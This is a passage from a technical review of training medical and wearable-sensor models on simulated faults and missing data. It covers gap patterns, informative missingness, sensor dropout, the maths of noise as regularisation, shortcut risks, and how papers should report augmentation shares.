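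Faults also occur together, and combining them at random can produce physically impossible cases. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a cooling fan could slow down before or during a rise in temperature, but never after it. For a hospital ward, a simulated finger clip that slips off should disrupt both the oxygen saturation and pulse rate readings, but not the ECG.

Developers then need a number to replace the dash. They usually choose zero, which some broken sensors also send. *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks* (Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues, 2018) calls this fault "stuck-at-zero" in car sensors. But most developers standardise their data first, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and zero then means "average". If the average heart rate in the training data is 85, the model receives the same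 input for a disconnected sensor as for a heart rate of 85.

The remedy is to give the model a mask, a second series that holds 1 where a reading exists and 0 where it is missing. Liu and colleagues also give the model the time since the last valid reading, so it can tell a ten-second gap from a two-hour one.

### Scattered losses and long gaps

A paper that reports only "20% missing data" leaves out whether the missing readings were scattered or consecutive. For example, a patient's heart rate might be recorded once a minute for 100 minutes, including a ten-minute episode of rapid heartbeat. If each reading independently has a 20% chance of going missing, the longest gap usually lasts two or three minutes, and a straight line between the neighbouring readings fills most gaps quite well. The chance of losing the whole episode is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

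If the 20 missing readings instead form one continuous gap at a random position, the gap can start at any of 81 minutes. Eleven of those starting points hide the entire episode, provided it isn't close to either end of the recording. The chance of losing the episode is therefore about one in seven, although the share of missing data is the same.

*A Cardiorespiratory Foundation Model Pretrained on Ten Physiological Signals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes CARMEN, a model for operating rooms and intensive care units (ICUs). CARMEN learns by reconstructing hidden parts of monitor recordings. The researchers hid stretches of 6 to 16 seconds, long enough to contain a full breath, because the model could have filled in isolated quarter-second gaps by interpolating from the signal on either side.

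In *LSM-2*, Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder long gaps are for a Google model that reconstructs a day of data from wearable devices. The mean squared error was 0.20 when 80% of the data was hidden in randomly chosen ten-minute pieces, but 0.45 when a single 60-minute gap hid only 4% of the day. The length of the gap is probably not the only reason, because when pieces go missing at random, some of the model's 26 signals are still available at almost any minute and help it estimate the others.

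### Failures that follow the hardware

In real equipment, which sensors fail together depends on how the devices are built. A flat battery stops every sensor in a device, while a broken gyroscope leaves the accelerometer beside it working. Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, based a simulator on this idea for MCSTN, a model that recognises activities from wearable motion sensors.

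For each altered example, the simulator picks one or two of five kinds of failure, draws a severity for each, and produces a mask. It multiplies this mask by the mask of gaps already in the recording, so a simulated fault never marks a missing reading as present. It adds Gaussian noise to the remaining readings on a separate schedule, because noise and missing data are different problems.

The table shows how many percentage points macro-F1 falls when 30% of the data is missing. The recordings come from four people wearing 19 devices with 113 channels in total. For comparison, the researchers trained the Transformer, a standard neural network, with the same simulated faults.

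| Failure | What goes missing | Loss, Transformer | Loss, MCSTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Isolated readings | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Block | A stretch of time | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Axis | Individual channels, such as one direction of movement | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Modality | One type of sensor in a device, such as its gyroscope | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Node | A whole device | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Blocks did only slightly more damage than isolated losses, probably because each example here lasts one second, and a person who is walking at the start of a second is usually still walking at the end. A gap matters much more when the model has to reconstruct what happened during it or detect an event that might fall inside it, so this finding need not contradict the LSM-2 result.

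The Transformer performed worse when it lost scattered channels than when it lost whole devices. To explain a similar weakness in their own model, Fan and colleagues suggest that axis failures affect more of the body because they remove channels from many devices at once.

Training on the simulated failures improved every model the researchers tried, by an average of 1.0 to 4.6 points under faults. MCSTN improved from 88.2 to 91.7. These are all matched tests, and the researchers did not simulate drift, clipping or clock errors.

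A version of MCSTN trained without the mask scored almost as well as the full model under isolated losses (93.0 against 93.4), but much worse under modality failures (83.2 against 91.6). A developer who tested only isolated losses would have concluded that the mask added little.

The recordings already contained many real gaps, which the researchers filled by linear interpolation in the main experiments. When they kept the gaps and retrained the models, MCSTN lost 2.2 points and an older design called DeepConvLSTM lost 6.4, even without simulated faults. MCSTN's loss was about the same as its average loss from the simulated failures (2.0 points). Anyone who reports results on "clean" sensor data should therefore state how they handled the original gaps.

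### Learning from gaps that already exist

Wearable data contain so many real gaps that developers can train on those gaps directly. In the LSM-2 dataset, which covers 60,440 people, no day was complete. On average, 49% of a day's data was missing, even after the researchers had discarded days with more than 80% missing.

Xu and colleagues first mark the real gaps, then hide part of the remaining data and train the model to reconstruct it. They score the model only on the parts they hid, because nobody knows the true values in the real gaps. For each example they choose one of three patterns:

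- 80% of the short pieces, chosen at random, to imitate noise.
- Every sensor at half of the time points, to imitate a device that is off the body.
- Half of the signals for the whole day, to imitate sensors that are switched off.

Marking the real gaps and hiding data in varied patterns both reduced the error on long gaps, like those people leave when they take a watch off. When the researchers filled the real gaps instead of marking them, the error on a 60-minute gap rose from 0.45 to 0.62. When they marked the real gaps but hid only random pieces, the error on random pieces fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19, but the error on a 60-minute gap rose from 0.45 to 0.58.

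### Gaps that carry information

Sensor readings often stop for reasons related to the patient's condition or care, which is called informative missingness. For example, a confused patient pulls off the finger clip, staff disconnect the monitor to wheel the bed to surgery, or a patient deteriorates and the readings stop while a team works on them.

Statisticians traditionally distinguish three cases. Data are missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a radio link fails. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data. For example, nurses may measure blood pressure less often in patients whose earlier readings were stable. Data are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on something unrecorded, such as the missing value itself. For example, an oximeter may lose its signal because hardly any blood is reaching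 the finger. *A Kernel to Exploit Informative Missingness in Multivariate Time Series from EHRs* (2020) argues that these categories are not always sufficient in medicine, because gaps may also be correlated with additional variables.

Research has found that gaps in hospital records help predict outcomes. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) attributes gaps in intensive care records largely to caregivers' decisions. Its models predicted better when they received the gaps as an input than when the researchers filled them in by rule of thumb. The paper also trains models on the pattern of gaps alone to measure how well it predicts outcomes. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) finds a similar link between gaps and outcomes in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and introduces a network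 that uses both a mask marking the missing values and the time since the last measurement.

*Missingness as Stability* (2019) describes two ways missing laboratory tests can be informative. How often doctors test a patient reflects how ill the patient is overall, and doctors order some tests only when they suspect a particular problem. A mask of ones and zeros marking which values are missing captures part of this information, but *Understanding Missingness in Time-series Electronic Health Records for Individualized Representation* (2024) argues that such masks are too simple to describe each patient's own pattern of gaps.

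Random dropout removes the link between gaps and illness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate. The finger clip comes off 60 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900, leaving gaps in their readings. Of the 240 patients with a gap, 25% deteriorate, compared with about 5% of those without one, so a gap is a useful warning.

Suppose the developers start from complete recordings and simulate a removed clip in a random 24% of patients. The number of gaps is the same, but about 10% of patients deteriorate whether or not they have a gap. The model learns to ignore gaps, so on a real ward it will ignore a gap that is a warning sign. If the developers instead keep the real gaps and add random ones to 30% of all patients, the link between gaps and deterioration is weaker but remains, and about 15% of patients with a gap deteriorate.

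Developers may have good reason to weaken the link between gaps in the data and the patient's condition. How often a sensor clip comes off, and how quickly someone puts it back, depends on staffing and equipment as well as on the patient. A model that relies on gaps may have learned a shortcut based on one ward's habits, and may do worse at a hospital where nurses replace the clip within a minute. Developers should decide whether they want the model to use gaps before they choose a simulator, because independent random dropout weakens the link whether or not they intend it to.

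*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) simulates more realistic gaps. The benchmark uses phone and watch data from 11,894 people and tests how well models fill in six kinds of gap, made by either structural or semantic masks. Structural masks remove random blocks of time or channels regardless of what the person was doing, while semantic masks remove data during particular activities, such as sleep or workouts. Heart rate during a workout differs from heart rate during the rest of the day, so a model cannot fill such a gap with the day's average and has to use the remaining channels.

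Even here, identifying the real gaps involved some guesswork. The data came from Apple's HealthKit, which does not record when data are missing, so an hour without steps might mean that the person sat still or that the phone was on a table. Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules to tell these apart. Their participants were also members of the public, and gaps from showering or charging a watch are a poor model of gaps in intensive care.

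For hospital data, developers could copy real gaps from one patient's recording into another's. This preserves how long the gaps last and which channels fail together, but if the second patient is chosen at random, it loses the link between gaps and illness, just as random dropout does. To keep that link, developers would need to pair patients in a similar condition, or make the chance of a gap depend on something recorded, such as movement, sedation or a transfer between wards.

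### Losing a whole sensor

In an early test of training with missing sensors, *Comparison of end-to-end neural network architectures and data augmentation methods*, Airaksinen, Vanhatalo and Räsänen (2021) recorded 22 infants of about seven months wearing a jumpsuit with a motion sensor on each limb. They trained networks to recognise seven categories of movement, such as turning and crawling. For each batch of training examples, the software had a 30% chance of setting one randomly chosen sensor's readings to zero, which discourages a network from depending on a single limb.

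The researchers then removed one or two of the four sensors from the test recordings, trying every combination. Training with sensor dropout raised the average F1 score by 5.5 percentage points with one sensor missing and by 12.5 points with two missing. Performance with all four sensors hardly changed. The result for two missing sensors is more interesting because training had never removed more than one at a time. Still, every failure was simulated, and the babies were developing normally and playing under a physiotherapist's supervision.

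The same study simulated lost Bluetooth packets. Each packet from the jumpsuit carries four readings, covering less than a tenth of a second, so the test removed readings in groups of four, whereas training removed individual values. The best network did as well with 25% of packets missing as with none, even when no values had been removed in training. Removing values in training did not help it with 50% of packets missing either, though it did help simpler networks.

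Lee and colleagues tested CARMEN on a harder medical question, predicting which patients would have a long stay in intensive care. They used the 663 patients who had all four relevant signals: an ECG, a pulse signal from a finger clip, arterial pressure and a breathing signal. With all four, the AUC-ROC was 0.737. Without arterial pressure, it fell to 0.708, a loss of 0.029 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.052). Removing any one of the other signals made no significant difference.

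For these figures, the researchers retrained the model's final layer after removing each signal. This estimates how well CARMEN would work at a hospital that never records a given signal, such as arterial pressure. It doesn't estimate the effect of a sensor failing during use, when the model would not be retrained. When the researchers removed a signal only in testing, without retraining the final layer, the loss ranged from 0.005 to 0.032, depending on the signal.

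Doctors usually insert an arterial line when a patient needs close monitoring, so whether the signal exists is itself informative. Testing only patients who had all four signals isolated the effect of losing the measurement, but the result may not apply to most patients, who lack at least one signal.

### Why a score may not change

If a model scores the same after losing a sensor, the other inputs may contain the same information, or the model may have gained little from that sensor. Only the first case is evidence that the model can cope with losing something it needs.

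Suppose a model receives heart rate from both an ECG and a finger clip, and removing the clip doesn't change its score. The developers then remove both sensors and compare the result with removing the ECG alone. If the score drops much further with both removed, the clip was a working backup. If it drops no further, the model was getting nothing useful from the clip.

CARMEN's results for low blood oxygen during surgery suggest that its input signals were redundant. The model received only three breathing signals, and removing any one of them made no significant difference, so any two must have been roughly enough to predict as well as all three. By contrast, CARMEN's AUC-ROC for dangerous pressure inside the skull fell by 0.303 without the pressure signal, and LSM-2's F1 score for recognising activities fell from 0.47 to 0.20 without the accelerometer.

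Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026), in *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*, report a much smaller drop in performance. Their model predicts which patients will return to intensive care within 30 days, using eight vital signs from the first 48 hours together with diagnosis codes, clinical notes and administrative data. They tested it on 20,000 stays from MIMIC-III, repeating the experiment 20 times. With 30% random dropout in the vital signs, the average AUC-ROC fell from 0.8258 to 0.8254. The researchers call this remarkable stability and attribute it to the safety margin provided by the other kinds of data.

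Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the dropout had little effect because the vital signs contributed little to the score. A version of the model without clinical notes scored 0.8251 with the vital signs and 0.8227 after the researchers retrained it without them. Removing every vital sign lowered the score by only 0.0024, so the effect of losing 30% of them would be hard to detect when scores vary by about 0.01 between runs. A model given only vital signs scored just 0.623. The paper's attribution analysis does show that vital signs shifted individual predictions, but they barely improved the model's ranking of patients. The dropout test therefore provides almost no evidence about how a model that depends on vital signs would handle a loose electrode.

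The data also seem to have contained many gaps already. The paper's table of patient characteristics gives an average body temperature of 68.9°F (20.5°C), which is far too low for living patients. Zeros in place of missing readings would explain it. The average was 81.7°F for patients who returned to intensive care and 67.5°F for those who did not, so temperatures were probably missing more often for patients who did not return. Newborns may account for much of this difference, since 22% of the patients who did not return had been in neonatal intensive care, compared with 7% of those who did. Unlike the simulated gaps, which were random, the real ones were therefore probably related to whether a patient returned.

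### Glucose sensors

Developers based most of the simulators above on their own judgement of what a fault looks like. For continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear on the skin, researchers instead fitted models of the sensors' errors to real recordings.

These monitors measure glucose in the fluid under the skin, which lags behind glucose in the blood. If the delay is 10 minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. It would show 90 when the true value is 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. The readings also contain random noise and calibration errors that change over the days of wear.

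*Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Sensors* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2008) compared sensor readings with frequent blood measurements and found that the errors did not follow a Gaussian distribution and that each error resembled the one before it. Simulating them as independent Gaussian noise would make the sensor look better than it is. If independent errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, averaging 12 readings over an hour reduces it to about 3 mg/dL, but averaging does not reduce an error that lasts the whole hour.

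*Modeling the Glucose Sensor Error* (Facchinetti et al., 2014) used recordings from adults with type 1 diabetes who wore four sensors at once while researchers took frequent blood samples. The data made it possible to fit separate models for the delay, the calibration drift and the remaining noise. Few other medical sensors have been studied in such detail, although the method would work for any sensor that patients can wear in duplicate alongside a trusted reference.

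In 2008 the FDA accepted this kind of simulation as a substitute for animal trials of systems that adjust insulin automatically. The simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, combines virtual patients with models of sensors and insulin pumps. Kovatchev and colleagues describe the decision in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). Developers could use the simulator to show that a system was ready for human trials, but they still had to run those trials.

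## How altered training data changes what a model learns

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, *y* for the correct answer, and *L* for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Without noise injection, training minimises the average of

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*).

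With noise injection, an alteration *g* changes a share *s* of the inputs, and training minimises the average of

(1 − *s*) *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *s* *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).

Both terms contain the same *y*, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the right answer with and without the fault. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* uses a variant that adds λ times the loss on an altered copy to the loss on each original. The two forms differ only by a constant factor. An altered share of one half corresponds to a λ of 1, and a share of 15% corresponds to a λ of about 0.18.

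### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

For small Gaussian noise, a short calculation shows what the altered examples add. The classic version is by Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Take squared loss, a single input, and noise *ε* with mean 0 and variance *σ*². A Taylor expansion approximates the output on the noisy input from the slope *f*′ and the curvature *f*″ at the original one:

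*f*(*x* + *ε*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *εf*′ + ½*ε*²*f*″.

Write *e* = *f*(*x*) − *y* for the error on the original input. Squaring the error on the noisy input and dropping everything beyond *ε*² gives

*e*² + 2*eεf*′ + *ε*²*f*′² + *eε*²*f*″.

The average of *ε* is 0 and the average of *ε*² is *σ*², so the average loss is

*e*² + *σ*²*f*′² + *σ*²*ef*″.

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes the model's sensitivity to its input, and with several inputs it sums the squared slopes for all of them. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 for each extra heartbeat per minute, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute. The penalty is (0.02 × 5)² = 0.01, and halving the slope would cut it to 0.0025. Training therefore produces a flatter response that fits the original data slightly worse.

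The third term is awkward because it can be negative. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, warn that it may encourage sharp curves if the predictions are too high or too low on average. Bishop showed that the term becomes negligible near the best solution if the noise is small, the model is flexible and there is plenty of data. The best output for each input is then the average of the correct answers for that input, to within an amount proportional to *σ*². The errors at that input therefore nearly cancel, and the term shrinks to order *σ*⁴. Individual errors can still be large, as when two patients with identical readings have different outcomes.

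Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, reach the same penalty by assuming that the model fits every training example exactly. (Their formula and Bishop's both print the curvature term with an extra factor of one half. Rifai and colleagues have the version above. The slip is harmless, since the term drops out.)

If only a share *s* of the examples is noisy, the penalty becomes *sσ*²*f*′². As long as the approximation holds, adding noise to 15% of the examples has the same effect as adding noise 39% as strong to all of them.

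### The linear case

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no curvature, and independent noise on the inputs changes its output by *w*₁*ε*₁ + *w*₂*ε*₂ + …, which has variance

*σ*²(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …).

The penalty is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) points out that this result is exact at any noise level. Statisticians call a linear model with this penalty ridge regression.

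Suppose a model estimates a value by multiplying one sensor's reading by a weight, *w*, on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance is 1. If the sensor reads the true value, the best weight is 1. If developers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every training example (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6 decibels), training minimises (1 − *w*)² + 0.25*w*², and the best weight is 0.8. The expected squared error on equally noisy readings falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but on clean readings it rises from 0 to 0.04 because every estimate is 20% too close to the average.

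Most medical classifiers output a probability and use a different loss, cross-entropy. For the simplest such model, logistic regression, Wager and colleagues find that the approximate penalty is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. That factor is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and less than 0.05 for one of 95%, so training with noise also pushes the model towards confident predictions. This could matter to a clinic that reads the outputs as risks. The penalty does not depend on the labels either, so the noise carries no information about which features are medically relevant.

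### Where the approximation stops holding

The calculation ignores terms of higher order than *ε*², but noise in practice is often too strong for those terms to be negligible. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* used random values up to the standard deviation of the whole recording. If they were spread evenly over that range, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5 decibels. Neither this noise nor simulated baseline wander significantly improved the models.

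A flat slope at the training points is also a weak guarantee of stability, since Rifai and colleagues note that it holds only for infinitesimally small changes. A function can be flat at a patient's exact reading and drop steeply at a slightly different one.

An experiment outside medicine shows that the slope penalty explains only part of the effect of adding noise. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, trained networks on small photographs and tested them on 15 kinds of artificial corruption. Ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy on the corrupted photographs. Penalising the slope directly gave 78–79%, and adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave 80.5%. If the approximation of noise as a slope penalty had held, these last two results should have matched. The noise also lowered accuracy on clean photographs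 from 95.1% to 92.5%.

Noise that looks faint in each pixel can still move an image far from the original. Each of these photographs contains 3,072 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value moves the image a total distance of about 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.8, and almost never much less. If every training image has this much noise, the model hardly ever receives anything close to a clean image, and it can fit that noise level best.

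### Two sensors that sometimes fail

A disconnected sensor is a large change, but its effect is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose two sensors both read the true value *x*, which again averages 0, and training sets each reading to zero independently with probability 0.2. The model multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results.

| Sensors working | Probability | Output, one sensor with weight 1 | Output, both with weight 0.5 | Output, both with weight 0.56 |
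|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | *x* | *x* | 1.11*x* |
| One | 0.32 | *x* or 0 | 0.5*x* | 0.56*x* |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected squared error | | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The errors are in units of the squared signal. A model that relies on one sensor is completely wrong whenever that sensor fails, so its error is 0.20. With equal weights *w*, the error is

0.64(1 − 2*w*)² + 0.32(1 − *w*)² + 0.04,

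which is smallest at *w* = 1/(2 − 0.2), or about 0.56. Training with failures thus cuts the error on faulty data almost in half. But when both sensors work, the output is 11% too high. For a patient whose heart rate is 18 beats above average, the model would estimate 20 above with both sensors working and 10 above with one.

Nearly all the benefit comes from spreading the weight across the sensors. A plain average reduces the error to 0.12 and is perfectly accurate on clean data. The larger weights reduce the error by less than 0.01 more, and they cause all of the error on clean data.

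The error in clean estimates depends on how the software implements dropout. Wager and colleagues use a common version that divides the surviving inputs by 0.8 to keep their average unchanged. In the two-sensor example, this would make clean estimates 11% too low. In linear regression, this kind of dropout is also a form of ridge regression, and *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes that the two are identical if the inputs are standardised. A model that also receives a mask showing which sensors work can avoid the problem by averaging only the working ones. Its error would be 0.04, all from cases in which both sensors fail.

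Training with simulated sensor failures helps only if the sensors carry overlapping information. If the two sensors measured unrelated things and the answer were their sum, the best weight for each would be 1 with or without simulated failures. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) relies on the 12 leads of an ECG largely repeating each other. For each recording in pretraining, the software draws a random number from 1 to 12 and keeps that many randomly chosen leads, hiding nearly half of them on average.

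Experiments outside medicine differ on whether this kind of training worsens performance on complete data. Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, trained a network to detect events such as small earthquakes from eight channels, setting each to zero with probability 0.2. This raised the AUC from 0.741 to 0.982 when four channels were missing, and the AUC with none missing was 1.000 with or without the change. But that task left little room for a loss in performance to show, and the AUC would be the same if all the outputs were 11% too high.

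*AffectVerse* (2026) describes a model that recognises emotions from several kinds of input. Hiding inputs during training with probability 0.30 reduced the drop in performance from 5.12% to 0.66% when an input was missing, but lowered performance by 1.95% when every input was present. With probability 0.15, performance with every input present fell by 0.57%.

### When the alteration hides the disease

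Noise injection assumes that the label is still true of the altered input and that the input still contains the evidence for it. The second assumption can easily fail for mammograms. Microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, may be only a few pixels wide. If a bright spot has a standard deviation of one pixel, a blur with a standard deviation of two pixels removes 80% of its peak brightness, and a little added noise can hide the rest. The training set then contains an image that is labelled as cancer but shows no visible sign of it. The model can reduce its error on that image only by memorising it or by using something else that correlates with the label, which may be a shortcut.

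Augmenting mammograms can accidentally alter or remove microcalcifications and tumours, which *Mam-Incept-Net* lists as a known problem. *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) warns that strong intensity changes can alter the edges of lesions in X-ray images, and that colour and texture changes can affect how cell nuclei look in tissue samples.

*Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that random flips and rotations slightly improved the models' validation AUC for breast cancer and knee injuries, while blurring and random changes in brightness and contrast lowered it. The suspected reason is that blur softens tissue borders, making a cancer look smoother and more oval, like a benign lump, but the researchers did not test this separately. A simple precaution is to have a radiologist read a sample of the altered images. If the radiologist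 can no longer make the diagnosis, the alterations are probably too severe.

### Learning the simulator's signature

A model can also learn to handle a simulated fault by recognising how the software made it. Wang, Noll and colleagues raised this concern in *Simulated MRI Artifacts* (2022), which simulated seven problems in brain MRI, including patient motion, uneven brightness and mislabelled scans. They used the simulations to test a network that outlines brain tumours. When the most severe motion was simulated in one important type of scan, the network's Dice score (the overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.907 to 0.720 for the most aggressive tumours.

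Wang and colleagues advise caution about training the network on the same simulations. They expect that a convolutional network would learn the pattern of the algorithms that generate the artifacts instead of the changes that real artifacts cause. They would prefer to train on real scans of varying quality, and they suggest comparing the two approaches. Their study did not test this expectation, because it did not train a model on the simulated artifacts.

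The public scans had the skull removed, so the researchers' simulator drew a bright band around each brain to stand in for it. The simulator also made the brightness uneven with five smooth round patches, each with a standard deviation of 75 pixels. A network might learn to correct for exactly five patches of that size and still fail on a real scanner, where the pattern of brightness is more complicated.

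Simulated sensor faults can have a simple pattern that a network learns to recognize. If every simulated failure is a run of exact zeros, for example, the network can learn to ignore exact zeros. It would then pass a test that uses the same simulated failures, but it would not have learned to ignore erratic voltages from a loose electrode or readings from a monitor stuck at 81.

### Noise as a shortcut

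Noise in training data sometimes reveals the label. Both *Mam-Incept-Net* and *MedDiffuseMix* note that developers widely use augmentation to correct class imbalance. Developers can do this by adding altered copies of examples from the rare class. If that class is the diseased one and the alterations include noise, the model can learn to treat noise as a sign of disease.

Suppose a dataset has 900 healthy patients and 100 with a disease, and the developers add eight noisy copies of each diseased record. Each class now has 900 records, but all 800 noisy ones are labelled as diseased. A program that calls every noisy record diseased and every clean one healthy would be right for 1,700 of the 1,800 records, or 94%, without using any medical information. If the developers build the test set in the same way, the program will score 94% on that too. On a ward, it would raise an alarm whenever a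 patient's movement made the recording noisy.

Developers can balance the classes by repeating diseased records if they then add noise to the same share of each class, at the same severity and with the same mixture of faults. A paper that uses augmentation for balance should report the altered share of each class, because an overall figure can hide a difference between classes.

### Noisy training and clean coughs

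Training on altered data has also reduced performance on clean data in a medical screening system. Grant, McLane and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations and Challenges for Real-World Deployment of an Acoustic-Based COVID-19 Screening System*, used recordings that members of the public had made of themselves coughing, breathing and counting aloud. Of the 965 people in the training data, 172 reported having COVID-19. The classifier was a small neural network, far simpler than current audio models.

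The researchers mixed sounds such as traffic, typing, vacuum cleaners and other people's voices into the recordings at seven signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 60 decibels. They trained separate models on the original recordings, on those with steady noise, and on those with changing noise, then tested each model under all three conditions.

Grant and colleagues found that added noise generally lowered performance. They say that training on noisy recordings could help in very noisy conditions, but the models did worse on clean recordings as the training noise increased. They suggest that the classifier had begun to associate the wrong features with COVID-19, and they recommend balancing the noise in training against controlling noise where people use the system.

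The study's design suggests two possible reasons, although the study does not isolate the cause. The noisy training sets do not seem to have included unaltered recordings, so models trained on them may never have received a clean cough. The system also cut each recording into 40-millisecond pieces and discarded the quiet ones. Background noise can make a pause loud enough to keep, and a piece containing only traffic noise would then carry the label of the person who had been coughing.

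### Protection only against the changes supplied

The penalty calculation also shows why training on one fault may not help with another. Suppose a linear model uses two neighbouring samples of an ECG, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Baseline wander changes slowly, so it shifts both samples by almost the same random amount. If that amount has variance *σ*², the penalty is *σ*²(*w*₁ + *w*₂)².

With weights of 10 and −10, this penalty is zero. The model's output depends only on the difference between the samples, so baseline wander does not affect it. But muscle noise can push neighbouring samples in different directions. If it is independent in each sample, with variance *σ*² in each, it adds 200*σ*² to the expected squared error. Adding only baseline wander to the training data would not discourage these weights, and could even push the model towards them.

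Adding independent Gaussian noise to every input can change the data in any direction, but most directions lead away from anything a hospital would record. Jacobsen and colleagues explain that real data tend to lie near a much smaller surface within the space of possible inputs, and that Gaussian noise is usually almost perpendicular to this surface. In their analysis, training with noise that follows the surface penalises a model only for sensitivity to changes along it. They tested this on simple geometric shapes such as spheres, not on medical data. Still, a different scanner or a patient lying at a slight angle produces another realistic image, and training with Gaussian noise may do little to prepare a model for it.

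In Kireev and colleagues' experiment, training with Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on noisy photographs but reduced it on those with simulated weather or digital distortions. Kurosawa found that after the same training with missing channels, two convolutional networks performed close to chance under heavy noise, while a more elaborate network kept an AUC of 0.939. Training against one fault can therefore protect against another, but it does not always do so.

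## Choosing how much of the data to alter

After choosing which faults to simulate, developers have to decide how many training examples to alter and how strong to make the faults. Papers often report these decisions only in a phrase such as "30% augmented", which can describe very different training sets.

### Five meanings of "30% augmented"

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 original recordings. The table shows what a model might receive in one epoch.

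| What the developers did | Unaltered examples | Altered examples | Altered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced 300 originals with altered versions | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Kept every original and added 300 altered copies | 1,000 | 300 | 23% |
| Gave each recording a 30% chance of alteration in every epoch | About 700 | About 300, different ones each time | About 30% |
| Gave each of three faults its own 30% chance | About 343 | About 657 | About 66% |
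| Altered 30% of the length of every recording | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

If developers add altered copies equal to a fraction *r* of the originals, the altered share of the training data is *r*/(1 + *r*). Adding copies equal to 30% of the originals therefore gives an altered share of 0.30/1.30, or about 23%. An altered share of 30% requires about 429 copies per 1,000 originals, and one altered copy of every original gives 50%.

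The two figures are easy to confuse in the bank sensor study by Liu and colleagues. In each epoch, every training window had a 30% chance of producing one altered copy, which the model received along with the original. The paper gives the augmentation percentage as 30%, but altered copies made up about 23% of the expected records per epoch, because they raised the total from 5,209,680 to 6,772,584.

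Altering the same share of the data can produce different training sets, depending on whether the recordings are chosen once or again in every epoch. If developers choose 300 of 1,000 recordings once and replace them, the model never trains on clean versions of those 300 or faulty versions of the other 700. If the software chooses 300 at random again in every epoch, only about 28 recordings will never have been altered after ten epochs, and practically all will have appeared clean at least once. The model also gets new noise each time, which makes the noise harder to memorise.

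Adding 300 altered copies to 1,000 original examples also makes each epoch longer, so the model may improve simply because it has trained for more steps. For a fair comparison, the model trained without altered data needs the same number of training steps.

For images, the share of each example can matter as much as the share of examples. Parreño Centeno, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology*, pasted real artefacts, such as folds and pen marks, onto images of breast tissue while training a model to outline tumours. The researchers compared this with erasing regions of the same shape and with pasting in clean tissue that covered the same area on average. The real artefacts helped more, and because the coverage matched, the difference can't be put down to how much of each image had changed. (The test images also carried pasted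 artefacts, though not ones used in training.)

A paper should therefore report at least:

- the altered share, counted over everything the model receives in an epoch, for each class and each kind of fault
- the severity, as a range and a distribution if it varies
- how many faults one example can carry, and how much of the example each fault affects
- whether altered examples replace the originals or are added to them
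- whether the software chooses the examples and draws the noise once or in every epoch

A paper can describe most of these choices in one sentence, for example: "In every epoch, we replaced a random 20% of the ECGs in each class with versions that had one fault, either muscle noise or baseline wander with equal probability, at a signal-to-noise ratio drawn evenly between 6 and 24 decibels."

### The chest X-ray experiment

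Chuah, Yan and colleagues ran the main medical experiment on how much of the data to alter, reported in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (2024). They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays of children aged one to five, using 4,708 images for training and 624 for testing. They shrank all the images to 28 by 28 pixels to save computing time.

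The researchers used software to design ten slightly different networks, so that the result would not depend on a single design. They trained each network on clean images, then retrained it with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images altered. They repeated the retraining separately for Gaussian noise, higher contrast, rotation, tilt and blur, which made 26 versions of each network and 260 in all. Altered images replaced their originals, so the training set stayed the same size.

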